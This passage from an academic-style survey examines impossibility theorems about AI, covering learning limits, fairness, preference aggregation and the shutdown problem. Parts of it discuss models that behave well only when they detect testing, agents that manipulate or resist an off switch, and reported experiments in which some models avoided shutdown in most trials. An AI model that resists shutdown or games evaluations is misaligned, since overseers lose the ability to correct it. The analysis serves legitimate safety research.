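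Any such proof would probably also assume that P and NP differ. Guerzhoy (2026), in *Taxonomizing Arguments for Language Model Skepticism*, questions that assumption here, because physical processes on Earth have already produced beings with human-level language. If producing them is intractable unless P equals NP, then either P equals NP or something exponentially unlikely happened. This argument works only against a claim that covers natural processes as well as engineering. It also overlooks a simpler explanation that follows from Guerzhoy's own reply to van Rooij and colleagues. The general problem may be intractable even though the one case that evolution solved was not a hard one.

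### The claim in 2026

Van Rooij and Guest restated the claim in *Combining Psychology With Artificial Intelligence* (*Current Directions in Psychological Science*, 2026). They write that van Rooij and colleagues have shown that training AI to reach human-level cognition is intractable, and that the sun will die out before anyone creates AGI this way. The theorem could not support that prediction even if D did describe human behaviour, because it describes how fast the required resources grow but doesn't give the time needed at any particular size.

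Some of the wording became more cautious before publication. In a preprint, van Rooij and Guest wrote that AI systems "cannot possibly" approximate human cognition and behaviour in any reliable way, but in the published version they wrote that the systems "cannot realistically" do so in any reliable, domain-general way. They also conceded in a footnote to the preprint that AI may match people on well-defined tasks. Van Rooij and colleagues had argued in 2024 that engineers could not build a human-like mind by combining such partial successes, because a fast way of building and combining the parts would solve AI-by-Learning. That argument relies on the same theorem and so has the same gap.

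The 2026 article does not respond to the objection about D or mention Guerzhoy, whose reply has since appeared in *Computational Brain & Behavior*, the journal that published the original theorem.

### What the theorem covers

The theorem applies only to learned systems. Dr. Ingenia has to find a program that fits examples of behaviour. Someone who wrote a program from a theory of how the mind works, or copied the structure of a brain, would be using information that the formal problem leaves out. Van Rooij and colleagues still conclude that engineers cannot feasibly recreate human cognition at all, which is a broader claim than the one they set out to prove.

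The theorem also does not cover every learned system. It applies to systems that learn to behave as people do, whereas AGI requires only the ability to do the tasks that people can do. A chess program that learned by playing against itself could beat every human player with moves that no person would choose, yet it would count as a failure by the standard of AI-by-Learning.

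## Arguments that data cannot settle what a system has learned

The theorem of van Rooij and colleagues concerns how long learning takes. Even a learner with unlimited time faces another difficulty, because any finite set of examples is consistent with many different rules. From this, some authors conclude that machines cannot learn what people know, and others conclude that people cannot find out what a machine has learned.

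### The no-free-lunch theorem

David Wolpert published the best-known result of this kind, the no-free-lunch theorem for learning from labelled examples, in 1996. A small case shows how it works. A learner has to label each of the eight strings of three binary digits with a 0 or a 1, and it has seen the correct labels of six:

| String | 000 | 001 | 010 | 011 | 100 | 101 | 110 | 111 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
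| Label | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 1 | 1 | ? | ? |

The obvious rule is that the label equals the first digit, which gives 1 for both of the remaining strings. But the six examples also fit the rule "1 if the first digit is 1 and the second is 0, otherwise 0", which gives 0 for both. There are four possible completions:

| True labels of 110 and 111 | Correct answers if the learner predicts 1, 1 | If it predicts 0, 0 | If it predicts 1, 0 |
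|---|---|---|---|
| 0, 0 | 0 | 2 | 1 |
| 0, 1 | 1 | 1 | 0 |
| 1, 0 | 1 | 1 | 2 |
| 1, 1 | 2 | 0 | 1 |
| Average | 1 | 1 | 1 |

Every learner averages one correct answer out of two, however it uses the six examples. Ebtekar, Hutter and Sutherland (2026), in *Understanding Generalization Requires Universal Induction*, prove the general case by counting. If there are *k* possible labels and the learner has seen *m* of *n* inputs, then *k*ⁿ⁻ᵐ functions fit the examples, and at every unseen input equal numbers of them give each label. By the formula in *No Free Lunch versus Occam's Razor in Supervised Learning* (2011), a learner choosing among ten labels is wrong on 90% of unseen inputs on average.

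The average treats all completions as equally likely, as if each of the eight labels were chosen by tossing a fair coin. The theorem is correct, but this assumption already rules out learning, because the first six tosses don't help anyone predict the last two. If instead the completion 1, 1 has a probability of 70% and the other three have 10% each, a learner that predicts 1, 1 gets 80% of its answers right on average, and one that predicts 0, 0 gets 20%.

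### Inductive bias

A learner can beat chance only if it has a built-in preference for some completions over others, called its inductive bias, and the completions it prefers are in fact more likely. Guerzhoy made the same point in a reply to van Rooij and colleagues.

Real data are very unlike coin tosses. Goldblum, Finzi and colleagues (2023), in *The No Free Lunch Theorem, Kolmogorov Complexity, and the Role of Inductive Biases*, measure structure by Kolmogorov complexity, the length of the shortest program that outputs the data. Fewer than one in a million random strings of binary digits have a program at least 21 digits shorter than the string. Goldblum and colleagues used trained networks to compress the labels of two standard image collections enough to rule out random labelling with extremely high confidence.

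Goldblum and colleagues also found that neural networks favour simple patterns even on tasks far from those they were designed for. Networks designed for photographs still generalised when the researchers converted tables of data, on subjects such as airline delays, into images. Language models favoured simple number sequences even before training, when their weights were random.

Ebtekar and colleagues show that the theorem applies again when a learner tries to acquire its bias from experience, because the learner can infer nothing about the next problem from earlier ones if all sequences of problems are equally likely. They illustrate this with a toy model of evolution in which each creature in a vast population computes a fixed function and survives a day only if its function gives the right answer to that day's question. If every possible function is equally common at the start, the survivors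 of the first three days do no better than chance on the fourth. Evolution can produce good learners only if some functions are more common from the beginning, and Ebtekar and colleagues suggest that simple ones were, because molecules form simple computing machines more readily than complicated ones.

This is a version of David Hume's problem of induction, the question of what justifies expecting the future to resemble the past. It applies to people as much as to machines, so it can't show that people can learn something machines can't.

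### Why large networks generalise

Large networks have a bias that helps them generalise to new data, but researchers still disagree about how to explain it. An older explanation was that a learner generalises if it can represent only a limited range of functions, because it is then unlikely to fit the examples by accident. In 2017 Zhang and colleagues replaced the labels of training images with random ones and found that standard networks could fit these almost perfectly. The same networks did well on new images when trained with the true labels, so a limited range of functions could not explain why they generalised.

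Wilson (2025), in *Deep Learning is Not So Mysterious or Different*, argues that there is no harm in a learner being able to represent almost anything, provided it prefers simple solutions. For example, a polynomial with many terms can pass through any set of points. If training penalises the higher powers more heavily, it will still fit a straight line to points that lie on one, and use the higher powers only when the data require them.

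Wilson supports this with a long-established bound. Suppose that a trained model has a compressed size of *C* bits, that it learned from *n* independent examples, and that error is the fraction of wrong answers. With probability at least 1 − δ,

error on new cases ≤ error on the examples + √((*C* ln 2 + 2 ln *C* + ln(1/δ)) / 2*n*).

For a model that compresses to 10,000 bits after training on a million examples, the last term is about 0.06 at 99% confidence. So the model's error on new cases is at most about six percentage points higher than on the training examples, no matter how many functions the network could have represented.

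Sterkenburg, Herrmann and Romeijn (2026), in *Benign interpolation and Occam's razor*, think that such explanations leave a gap. Bounds of this kind are useful only if a compressible model fits the data, which depends on the problem. For example, no compressible model fits random labels. They know of no theorem that connects an individual model's simplicity to good generalisation without some such assumption. They also point out that a model's simplicity depends on the language used to describe it.

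*Revisiting the Volume Hypothesis* (2026) cites some evidence about how the preference arises. In work by Mingard and colleagues, networks with random weights computed simple functions far more often than complex ones, and generalisation got worse when the researchers changed the set-up to weaken this tendency.

Machines can learn whether or not anyone can explain why, so the lack of a full explanation does not support the argument that AI cannot be built. It matters more for control, because Wilson's bound assumes that new cases come from the same source as the examples. Without a fuller explanation, it is hard to predict how a network will behave on cases from other sources.

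### Gold's theorem on learning languages

Linguists had a similar debate decades earlier about how children learn to speak. In 1967 E. Mark Gold published a theorem about a learner that knows a list of candidate languages, each defined as a set of strings, and has to work out which one a teacher has chosen. The teacher presents every string in the chosen language at least once, in any order and with any repetitions, but never says which strings are not in it. The learner guesses after each string and succeeds if it eventually guesses the right language and never changes its guess again.

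Gold proved that no learner can succeed on every language in a list that contains all finite languages and at least one infinite one. A list made from a single letter is enough to show why. Language 1 contains only *a*, language 2 contains *a* and *aa*, language 3 adds *aaa*, and so on, while the infinite language contains every string of *a*'s. A teacher can defeat any learner as follows:

1. Repeat *a* until the learner guesses language 1.
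2. Add *aa*, and repeat the two strings until the learner guesses language 2.
3. Continue in the same way with each longer string.

If at some stage the learner never makes the expected guess, the teacher repeats the same strings forever, and the learner fails on the finite language made up of those strings. If the learner always makes the expected guess, the teacher eventually presents every string in the infinite language, but the learner keeps changing its guess and so fails on that language.

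The regular languages, one of the simplest families that computer scientists study, include all of these. Human languages seem to be more complicated, and children hear mostly grammatical sentences and get little explicit correction. Many linguists concluded that children must be born with knowledge of grammar that rules out most of the candidate languages.

The theorem implies that a learner in Gold's setting needs some restriction on the candidates, but not that the restriction has to be specific to language. Gold also mentioned other ways children might avoid the problem, such as by receiving corrections that researchers had not recognised. The theorem also depends on the teacher being free to present sentences in any order. In 1969 James Horning showed that a learner can identify certain probabilistic grammars from correct sentences alone if the sentences occur at random with the frequencies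 the grammar gives them. The absence of a sentence is then evidence, so if *aaa* never appears in a million random strings, it probably isn't in the language.

Language models learn to write grammatical sentences mainly from examples, without programmed rules of grammar. This is strong evidence that a learner does not need innate grammar to acquire grammatical competence. It does not contradict Gold's theorem, because the models don't have to identify a language exactly or cope with a hostile teacher. Producing new sentences is also easier than identifying the language they belong to. For any list of candidate languages that each contain infinitely many strings, some procedure will eventually produce only new, correct strings, even if it never identifies the language. The models also don't show how children learn. Developers train them on thousands of times more words than a child hears,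 so children may still depend on an innate bias that the models lack.

### What a person wants

An AI system that serves people's wishes has to learn those wishes, and one method is to infer them from behaviour. *Occam's razor is insufficient to infer the preferences of irrational agents* (Armstrong and Mindermann, 2017) models a person as a reward function *R*, which describes what they want, and a planner *p*, which turns those wants into actions. The planner includes the person's biases and mistakes. An observer sees only the resulting behaviour, *p*(*R*).

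Suppose that Ann chooses between tea and coffee every morning and always takes tea. At least three accounts fit:

| What Ann wants | How she chooses |
|---|---|
| Tea | She picks what she wants most |
| Coffee | She picks what she wants least |
| Neither in particular | She takes tea whatever she wants |

More observations of Ann's behaviour will not show what she wants. For any planner *p*, Armstrong and Mindermann define an opposite planner −*p*, which treats every reward function as *p* would treat its negative. Then (−*p*)(−*R*) = *p*(*R*), so a person with the opposite wants and the opposite way of choosing would behave identically in every situation. Asking Ann doesn't help either, because her answer is also behaviour. If she always acts against her wants, she may say "tea" because she wants coffee.

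A preference for simplicity lets learners get around the no-free-lunch theorem, but it doesn't help here. Reversing both parts of an account adds only a few symbols to its description, so the second account is about as simple as the first. Armstrong and Mindermann also show that some absurd accounts are among the simplest, such as the one in which Ann wants to do exactly what she does and never makes a mistake. They argue less formally that a realistic account is more complex, because it has to specify human biases in detail. For example, people will pay different amounts for the same goods depending on the last digits of their social security numbers, if they have just thought about those digits, and the effect seems to be stronger for chocolate than for wine.

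In the example with eight strings, the data fit more than one rule, and two more labels would have settled which was right. No amount of data on Ann's behaviour can settle whether she wants tea or coffee. Brcic and Yampolskiy call the first limit induction and the second indistinguishability.

Deciding what Ann wants requires what Armstrong and Mindermann call a normative assumption, which is an assumption about what counts as wanting something or choosing well. People constantly infer each other's preferences and often agree, so they must share some of these assumptions. Assuming that people usually choose what they want more often than chance would predict is enough to rule out the coffee account.

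Engineers already build in similar assumptions. A common one is that a person chooses an option with probability proportional to *e* raised to the power of its value. If tea is worth 1 to Ann and coffee 0, she takes tea with probability *e*/(*e* + 1), or about 73%. This assumption allows for random mistakes but not systematic ones. A system using it might infer that someone who keeps forgetting an umbrella likes getting wet. Armstrong and Mindermann's result rules out inferring preferences from behaviour without assumptions, but the practical difficulty is finding assumptions that are accurate enough.

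### Whether tests can show a model to be aligned

The philosopher Marcus Arvan argued in January 2025 that nobody can establish that a language model is aligned with human values. The argument, as he presents it in Scientific American's *AI Is Too Unpredictable to Behave According to Human Goals*, has three steps:

1. Researchers can observe a model, including the activity inside its network, in only a tiny fraction of the situations it might meet.
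2. Their observations will always fit both aligned and misaligned functions. One function is to tell people the truth. Another is to tell them the truth until gaining power over humanity at midnight on January 1, 2026, and then to lie.
3. Researchers therefore cannot know which function the model has learned until it misbehaves, and by then it may be too late to stop it.

That date has passed without any model gaining such power, but anyone can substitute a later one. The philosopher Nelson Goodman had earlier used the same device to pose a puzzle about induction. Every emerald examined so far has been green, but each has also been "grue", which means green if first examined before a certain future date, and otherwise blue.

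Arvan also concludes that misalignment is always far more probable than alignment, because infinitely more misaligned functions than aligned ones fit the evidence. This assumes, as the no-free-lunch theorem does, that all possibilities the data don't exclude are equally likely. By the same reasoning, a model that writes good English today will almost certainly write gibberish tomorrow, because infinitely many functions match its output so far and then switch to gibberish.

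The second step also applies to everything that engineers test. A bridge that has passed every load test might carry traffic safely until 2040 and then collapse for no reason. Engineers dismiss this possibility because they understand steel and concrete well enough to know that nothing in the bridge responds to the date. If Arvan's argument were sound as it stands, nobody could show that any bridge, aircraft or medicine was safe. It would also undermine his own proposal to rely on police, military and social practices that encourage good behaviour and deter bad behaviour, because the evidence that such incentives work is also finite.

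The comparison with engineering does not show that testing an AI model is as good as testing a bridge, because engineers have a theory of how bridges fail and researchers have no comparable theory of what a network will do in unfamiliar conditions. A bridge also cannot detect a test, but some products can. Volkswagen sold diesel cars whose software detected the official emissions test and cut pollution only during it. More tests of the same kind would not have revealed this, but measurements on ordinary roads did.

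In *On the Limits of Behavioral Alignment*, Santos-Grueiro (2026) argues that if models can detect signs of testing, test results may not distinguish a model that always behaves well from one that behaves well only during tests. Statistical inference normally assumes that behaviour does not depend on whether anyone is measuring it. Without that assumption, passing the tests shows only that a model behaves well when tested. Santos-Grueiro adds that tests are still useful for finding failures, but that telling the two kinds of model apart would take evidence beyond outward behaviour, such as information about the model's internal workings.

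The Volkswagen case suggests that developers could also remove the signs that distinguish tests from ordinary use. If a model cannot tell the two apart, standard statistical methods apply again. After 3,000 randomly chosen tests without a failure, a developer can be 95% confident that the model fails in fewer than one in 1,000 ordinary cases. This estimate covers only the conditions from which the developer drew the tests. Arvan is right that no safety test has examined how a model behaves when it really has power over humanity, and a convincing imitation of that situation would be very hard to build.

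Inspecting a model's weights could in principle show what it has learned before it misbehaves. A model that starts lying on a certain date must contain something that responds to the date, so its weights differ from those of a model that doesn't. Arvan objects that researchers interpret weights by observing the network in a limited number of cases. This is largely true of today's large models, but researchers have used verification software to prove properties of small networks for infinitely many inputs. The obstacles are therefore the size of the models and the difficulty of defining misbehaviour, rather than a logical limit on what evidence can show.

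### Written programs and people

These arguments apply mainly to learned systems, because examples and inductive bias determine what such a system does and nobody writes down the resulting rule. With a programmed system, a reviewer can look for the line of code that checks the date. But a reviewer who can only run the program is in much the same position as someone testing a trained network. Regulators were in that position with the Volkswagen software, a written program that they judged from the outside.

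Several of the arguments also apply to inferring what a person wants. Ann's past choices do not determine what she would choose in a new situation. This is the no-free-lunch problem, and a reasonable bias can help with it. A system that sees only outcomes people approve of may form too broad an idea of what is acceptable. As in Gold's theorem, more approved outcomes will not correct it, but people can correct it by objecting. Santos-Grueiro's argument applies too, because people may behave differently when someone is watching. Armstrong and Mindermann's result is specifically about people's wants, and it holds even for an observer who can predict everything a person will ever do.

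## Proofs that desirable properties cannot all be had together

Even with an exact specification of what people want, a machine might be unable to provide all of it. Trade-off theorems, as Brcic and Yampolskiy call them, show that no system can combine certain properties that each seem reasonable, such as accuracy, trust and human-level reasoning. Designers may be able to keep the other properties by giving up or weakening one, so in practice they have to choose which one.

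### Fair predictions for two groups

Some American courts use risk scores to estimate whether a defendant will reoffend. Journalists at ProPublica examined one such tool, COMPAS, and reported that among defendants who did not reoffend, black defendants were nearly twice as likely as white ones to be rated high risk. Northpointe, which made the tool, replied that a high-risk rating was equally reliable for both groups. Both claims were correct, and Chouldechova (2017) showed in *Fair prediction with disparate impact* that when groups reoffend at different rates, a tool whose high-risk ratings are equally reliable for each group must make errors at different rates across them.

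The proof relates four quantities. The base rate *p* is the share of a group that reoffends. Precision is the share of people rated high risk who reoffend, the miss rate is the share of reoffenders rated low risk, and the false-positive rate is the share of non-reoffenders rated high risk. They obey the equation

false-positive rate = *p*/(1 − *p*) × (1 − precision)/precision × (1 − miss rate).

Suppose that two groups of 1,000 people have base rates of 0.5 and 0.2, and that the tool has a precision of 0.8 and a miss rate of 0.2 in both:

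| | Group A | Group B |
|---|---|---|
| People who reoffend | 500 | 200 |
| Reoffenders rated high risk (80% of them) | 400 | 160 |
| Everyone rated high risk, if 80% of them reoffend | 500 | 200 |
| Non-reoffenders rated high risk | 100 | 40 |
| All non-reoffenders | 500 | 800 |
| False-positive rate | 100/500 = 0.20 | 40/800 = 0.05 |

The equation gives the same results: 1 × 0.25 × 0.8 = 0.20 for group A and 0.25 × 0.25 × 0.8 = 0.05 for group B. The tool could have a false-positive rate of 0.20 in both groups if its precision in group B fell to 0.5. It could have a rate of 0.05 in both with its precision unchanged, but it would miss 80% of the reoffenders in group A.

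In the COMPAS data, which cover 6,150 defendants, the base rates were 51% for black defendants and 39% for white defendants. If precision and miss rates had been equal for both groups, the equation implies that the false-positive rate for black defendants would have been about 1.6 times the rate for white defendants.

Kleinberg, Mullainathan and Raghavan (2016), in *Inherent Trade-Offs in the Fair Determination of Risk Scores*, proved a similar theorem for scores that express a probability. They require the scores to be calibrated in each group, so that 30% of the people with a score of 0.3 reoffend. They also require reoffenders to have the same average score *y* in both groups, and non-reoffenders the same average score *x*. In a calibrated group the scores add up to the number of reoffenders, so if a fraction *p* of the group reoffends, *py* + (1 − *p*)*x* = *p*, which gives *x* = (1 −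 *y*) × *p*/(1 − *p*). If *p* differs between the groups, this equation can hold for both only when *y* = 1 and *x* = 0, meaning every prediction is perfect. The three conditions can therefore be met together only if prediction is perfect or the groups have equal base rates. Asking for approximate fairness helps little, because a system that nearly meets all three conditions must be close to one of these two exceptions.

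The theorem holds for any method of assigning scores, so a human judge faces the same conflict. Which condition to relax depends on what the scores are for. Chouldechova shows that when high scores lead to longer sentences, unequal error rates can make average penalties harsher for one group. Other courts use risk scores to decide who gets help to avoid reoffending, where a false positive does less harm.

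### One ranking for many people

A system that serves many people has to deal with disagreement among them. In 1950 the economist Kenneth Arrow published a theorem about rules that combine individual rankings of three or more options into a group ranking. No rule for two or more people meets all of these conditions:

- It works whatever rankings people submit.
- The group ranking is complete and consistent, so if it puts A above B and B above C, it puts A above C.
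- If everyone prefers one option to another, so does the group.
- The group's ranking of two options depends only on how people rank those two.
- No one person's preferences always prevail.

Suppose that three people rank three ways a chatbot could answer a medical question:

| | First choice | Second choice | Third choice |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ann | Brief answer | Detailed answer | Referral to a doctor |
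| Ben | Detailed answer | Referral to a doctor | Brief answer |
| Cara | Referral to a doctor | Brief answer | Detailed answer |

By two votes to one, three voters prefer a brief answer to a detailed one, the detailed answer to a referral, and the referral to the brief answer. Majority voting therefore produces no consistent ranking.

Developers often train a reward model, which gives each answer a single score, on comparisons pooled from many people. Single scores always give a consistent ranking, so this method must violate another condition. If the data compared only the brief and detailed answers, the brief one would score higher. Once the data include comparisons with referrals, the preferences are symmetrical and the best-fitting scores are all equal. The group's ranking of the brief and detailed answers has changed although nobody's opinion of them has, so the method violates the fourth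 condition.

A chatbot can avoid this conflict by giving each person the answer they prefer, but that doesn't work for a decision that affects everyone, such as where to build a hospital. Eckersley (2019), in *Impossibility and Uncertainty Theorems in AI Value Alignment*, suggests that Arrow's theorem, which allows only rankings, may not apply to AI systems, partly because they might be able to compare how strongly different people feel. But strength of feeling is hard to measure, and Armstrong and Mindermann's result shows that behaviour does not reveal it without further assumptions.

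### Objectives that rank every population

Eckersley was more concerned about theorems in population ethics, which compares outcomes with different numbers of people. In these cases, knowing everyone's wishes might not help, because there may be no satisfactory way to balance total wellbeing, average wellbeing and the avoidance of suffering. One theorem by the philosopher Gustaf Arrhenius uses four conditions, which lead to a contradiction as follows:

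1. Some population P, whose members all have excellent lives, is at least as good as any population whose members all have lives barely worth living.
2. Improve every life in P slightly and add many people whose lives are worth living, but only just. The new population Q is no worse than P.
3. Replace Q with an equally large population R in which everyone has the same low welfare, slightly above that of the people just added. If there were enough of them, R is at least as good as Q, because it is equal and most people are better off.
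4. Improve every life in R slightly to get S, which is better than R.

Steps 2 to 4 imply that S is better than P. But lives in S are still barely worth living, so step 1 implies that P is at least as good as S.

An AI system that ranked every possible population would have to violate one of these conditions, even if it learned the ranking from people's judgements. Eckersley points out that such conflicts already affect small decisions, like how a hospital's software allocates doctors' time. Some philosophers avoid the contradiction by rejecting one of the conditions, but Eckersley thinks it would be irresponsible to build such a disputed choice into a machine.

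Eckersley instead proposes objectives that leave some comparisons open. In a partial ordering, the system may treat one outcome as neither better than, worse than, nor as good as another. At least two comparisons in the cycle must remain open, because if the system declined only to compare P with S, the other steps would still imply that S was better.

Alternatively, the system can assign a probability to each comparison. Every complete ranking violates at least one condition in a cycle of *n* comparisons, so the probabilities of violation add up to at least 1, and at least one of them must be 1/*n* or more. For the cycle above, the system must give at least one violation a probability of 25% or more.

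The main difficulty is deciding what to do when the system cannot rank its options. It can ask a person, choose at random or do nothing, but the theorem applies to the person too, and doing nothing also has consequences. Hospitals and governments make such decisions without a complete theory of population ethics. The theorem is therefore a reason to distrust a machine that is said to have one, but it is much weaker evidence that machines cannot serve many people acceptably.

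### An agent with an off switch

The best-known trade-off theorems about control concern shutdown. In *Corrigibility* (2015), Soares, Fallenstein and colleagues studied an agent that maximises expected utility, meaning that it assigns a number to each outcome and chooses the action whose possible outcomes have the highest average number, weighted by probability. They wanted the agent to shut down when someone pressed a button, to pursue its goal otherwise, and never to manipulate the button.

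Suppose that normal operation is worth 10 to the agent and shutdown after a press is worth *c*. The agent can leave the button alone or interfere with it, which reduces the value of normal operation to 9:

| Action | Chance of a press | Expected utility |
|---|---|---|
| Leave the button alone | 50% | 5 + 0.5*c* |
| Try to prevent a press | 10% | 8.1 + 0.1*c* |
| Try to cause a press | 90% | 0.9 + 0.9*c* |

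The agent does best by preventing a press if *c* is below 7.75, and by causing one if *c* is above 10.25. The safe range between these values narrows as interference becomes easier, until only a value of exactly 10 is safe. The range also moves whenever the agent's prospects change, so good luck could give the agent a reason to resist.

Soares and colleagues examined a remedy from Stuart Armstrong that continually adjusts the value the agent places on shutdown to match the value it expects from continuing. The agent then has no reason to spend resources changing the chance that someone presses the shutdown button, but it behaves as if nobody ever will. If it builds other machines, it will not accept even a slight inconvenience to make them obey the button too.

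The agent may also press the button to avoid bad news. Suppose a coin toss will bring the agent 10 for heads and 0 for tails, an average of 5. If it builds an arm that presses the button after tails, the button stays unpressed only after heads. Continuing is then worth 10, and the adjustment makes shutdown worth 10 too, so the agent expects 10 rather than 5 and builds the arm.

In *The shutdown problem*, Thornley (2024) proved more general theorems that do not assume the agent maximises expected utility. The first covers agents that plan at least one step ahead, have consistent preferences, prefer better chances of outcomes they like, and do not care about button manipulation in itself. If such an agent can interfere with the button without giving anything up, it will try to prevent a press if it prefers the button to stay unpressed, and try to cause one if it prefers the button to be pressed.

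The second theorem shows that an agent will often have such a preference if its preferences are complete, that is, if it regards two options as equally good whenever it prefers neither. Thornley imagines an agent that prefers discovering more facts to discovering fewer. It can discover zero to five facts in either a short run or a long one, which gives 36 possible pairs of a short run and a long run. If the agent regards the two runs in a pair as equally good, adding one fact to either run makes the agent prefer that run. It can therefore regard the runs as equally good in at most six of the 36 pairs, and it must have a preference in the rest.

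The third theorem is that patient agents will sometimes give something up to interfere with shutdown. An agent that would give up 50 facts now for 101 later may also give up 50 now to prevent a shutdown that would keep it from getting the 101. Agents need patience to be useful, so making them too impatient to resist shutdown would make them less useful.

### Which condition to relax

Developers could train an agent to dislike interfering with the button. Thornley doubts that anyone could be confident in the result, because an agent punished for blocking the button might learn to avoid only the methods it had tried in training. It might still deceive its operators or copy itself elsewhere.

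Thorstad (2026), in *Revisiting the shutdown problem*, thinks this makes the problem look harder than it is. A dog may want to eat something disgusting and still drop it when told to. Similarly, a request to shut down gives a machine new information, including a warning that carrying on may be harmful, and a machine that cares at all about people's wishes has a reason to comply. Thornley's theorems do not rule out such a machine. Thorstad argues that an argument for catastrophe therefore needs a further premise, that future machines will care too little about people's wishes to heed an urgent warning. The paper does not show how to make a machine that will heed such a warning.

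*Shutdownable Agents through POST-Agency* (Thornley, 2025) proposes giving up completeness instead. The agent would have preferences only between runs of the same length. It would prefer five facts to four in a short run, but would choose at random between a short run with five facts and a long run with 5,000. Under some further conditions, it would act as if it could not affect when it was shut down, and so would not give up anything to delay or hasten shutdown. This would hold even if its other preferences were bad.

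*Towards shutdownable agents via stochastic choice* (Thornley, Roman and colleagues, 2024) trains such agents with a reward that falls when an agent keeps choosing runs of the same length. The agent cannot remember its earlier choices, so it does best by varying the length at random. The method worked well in simple agents.

One objection from decision theory is that incomplete preferences can be exploited. A series of trades may leave the agent paying for something it could have had for free, so the agent might complete its preferences to protect itself. Thornley replies that the agent could make a plan and stick to it. Some philosophers consider sticking to the plan irrational, but engineers only need to know whether they can train an agent to do it.

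Thorstad raises a more practical objection. Neutrality stops an agent from resisting its operators, but it also stops the agent from prolonging useful work that nobody wants to end. In an experiment by Cullen and colleagues, agents collected coins on a small grid, and some could press a button to get more time. In Thorstad's example, the button extends a run from two steps to five, and a fully neutral agent presses it only half the time, however many coins the extra steps would bring.

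*Shutdown seeking AI* (Goldstein and Robinson, 2024) relaxes a different condition by allowing the agent to want to be shut down. If the agent escaped human control, it would switch itself off rather than harm anyone. Soares and colleagues had warned that an agent unable to reach its own shutdown button might behave dangerously to make people press it. Goldstein and Robinson consider this problem less serious.

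*Why AI Safety Requires Uncertainty, Incomplete Preferences, and Non-Archimedean Utilities* (Benavoli, Facchini and Zaffalon, 2025) treats shutdown as part of a broader problem in which a machine assists a person. Its solution uses lexicographic preferences, in which one consideration outweighs any amount of another. *The Law of Stop* (2026) notes that this solution works only if the machine's surroundings can cope with the switch to a safe state.

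### Behaviour and preferences in learned systems

The fairness theorems constrain the pattern of results, so they apply equally to a formula written by hand and a trained network. Arrow's theorem likewise applies to any procedure that combines people's rankings into one.

The shutdown theorems also depend on assumptions about how an agent chooses. The theorems of Soares and colleagues apply directly to an agent programmed to maximise a utility function. A network trained by rewarding certain behaviour need not contain a utility function or choose as if it had one. Its choices might depend on how someone words a request, for example, or form a cycle in which it picks A over B, B over C and C over A. Thornley's theorems would apply to any trained system that met all his conditions, whatever its inner workings.

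Training can push a system toward complete preferences or away from them. Thornley counts an agent as preferring one option to another if it reliably chooses that option, and as lacking a preference if it chooses between them at random. When an agent can always tell what situation it is in, some fixed choice in each situation is optimal, so training may produce complete preferences. When it can't always tell, choosing at random may be the only optimal policy.

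Victoria Krakovna and János Kramár tried to show that trained agents are likely to avoid shutdown in unfamiliar situations. As Thorstad explains, their argument assumes that goals are equally likely if they fit the training equally well. For a sufficiently patient agent, any goal that favours shutdown has a counterpart that favours some state the agent can keep returning to. If there are many such states, only a small share of goals favour shutdown. The no-free-lunch theorem makes a similar assumption, which real networks do not satisfy. For example, Thorstad points out that once a model has learned not to steal one kind of snake, it is unlikely to steal another.

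Experiments give mixed evidence. Thorstad describes tests by Schlatter and colleagues in which OpenAI's o3 and GPT-5 and xAI's Grok 4 avoided shutdown in 88% to 95% of trials to finish a set of mathematics problems. When the prompt told them to allow shutdown, the rate fell to 2% for o3 and 0% for GPT-5, but only to 72% for Grok 4. Researchers at Google DeepMind later eliminated the resistance in three leading models by explaining more clearly how to comply. A fixed preference for staying on would not explain such large changes. The models may have been following the instruction they treated as more important, in which case the theorems do little to explain why they resisted.

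## Arguments against machines that follow rules

The shutdown theorems apply to machines with orderly preferences. Much older arguments, which assume only that a machine follows rules, are meant to show that it can never match people.

### Lady Lovelace's objection

In 1842 Ada Lovelace wrote that the Analytical Engine, a mechanical computer Charles Babbage had designed but not built, had "no pretensions to originate anything" and could do whatever people knew how to order it to do. Later readers took this as an argument that no machine can have ideas of its own. Turing agreed with the physicist Douglas Hartree that Lovelace had described the machines of her time and had not ruled out others. He added that the Analytical Engine was a universal computer, so with enough speed and storage it could have imitated any other digital computer. If any digital computer could originate something, the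 Analytical Engine could too.

Another version of the objection is that machines can never surprise people. Turing replied that they often surprised him, because he had not fully worked out what his own instructions implied. He had also written a small program that answered one sixteen-figure number with another, and he defied anyone to predict its replies to new numbers from its earlier replies. His point also matters for control, because even someone who wrote every rule may not know what the rules will lead to. Controlling a machine would be easy if it did only what people foresaw.

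Turing's main answer was to propose educating a machine like a child. He estimated that about sixty programmers, working at his speed, might need fifty years to write a program that played the imitation game well, and he hoped teaching would be quicker. Rewards and punishments alone would convey very little information, so he also wanted to give the machine orders in some language.

Someone can teach a machine a task without knowing how to write down the steps. A defender of Lovelace could say that the programmers still ordered the machine to learn. But parents and schools also shape what children think, so this version of the objection no longer rules out a machine doing anything that people can do.

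### Knowledge that nobody can write down

Turing also discussed the argument that people cannot be machines because no set of rules covers everything they should do. For example, drivers should stop at a red light and go at a green one, but a faulty traffic light might show both. Turing agreed that such rules are always incomplete. But he distinguished these rules of conduct, which a person can state and follow, from laws of behaviour, such as the law that people squeak when pinched. A person without complete rules of conduct may still obey laws of behaviour, and so may still be a kind of machine.

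In *Alchemy and Artificial Intelligence*, a paper for RAND, Dreyfus (1965) argued that the lack of complete rules was holding AI back. He surveyed game playing, problem solving, translation and pattern recognition, and found that each had early success and then stagnated. Herbert Simon, one of the founders of AI, had predicted in 1957 that a computer would be world chess champion within ten years, but in 1960 a program he had helped write lost to a ten-year-old novice in 35 moves.

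Dreyfus argued that computers are limited by their need for complete and unambiguous information, and gave the example of betting on horses. People usually consider a horse's age, jockey and past results. Occasionally something else decides the race, such as the horse's allergy to goldenrod or a quarrel between the jockey and the owner. A program that checked every fact that might matter would never finish, and one that ignored some of them would sometimes do worse than an intelligent person. Dreyfus thought people escape this dilemma by keeping such possibilities at the edge of their awareness without listing them. However, people also overlook things, and Dreyfus admitted that a program using only the usual facts might predict races better than the average human forecaster.

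He saw a similar problem in language. The meaning of a word depends on its context, but the context consists of other words whose meanings depend on that word. A program that had to settle meanings one at a time could therefore never start. The argument doesn't rule out programs that start with rough guesses and adjust them all together.

Dreyfus sorted intelligent activities into four areas and gave a verdict on each:

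| Area | Examples | Prospects for digital computers |
|---|---|---|
| Simple association | Word-by-word translation with a dictionary | Good |
| Simple formal tasks | Tic-tac-toe, reading a typed page | Good |
| Complex formal tasks | Chess, go | Limited |
| Non-formal tasks | Riddles, translation that requires understanding, recognising distorted patterns | None |

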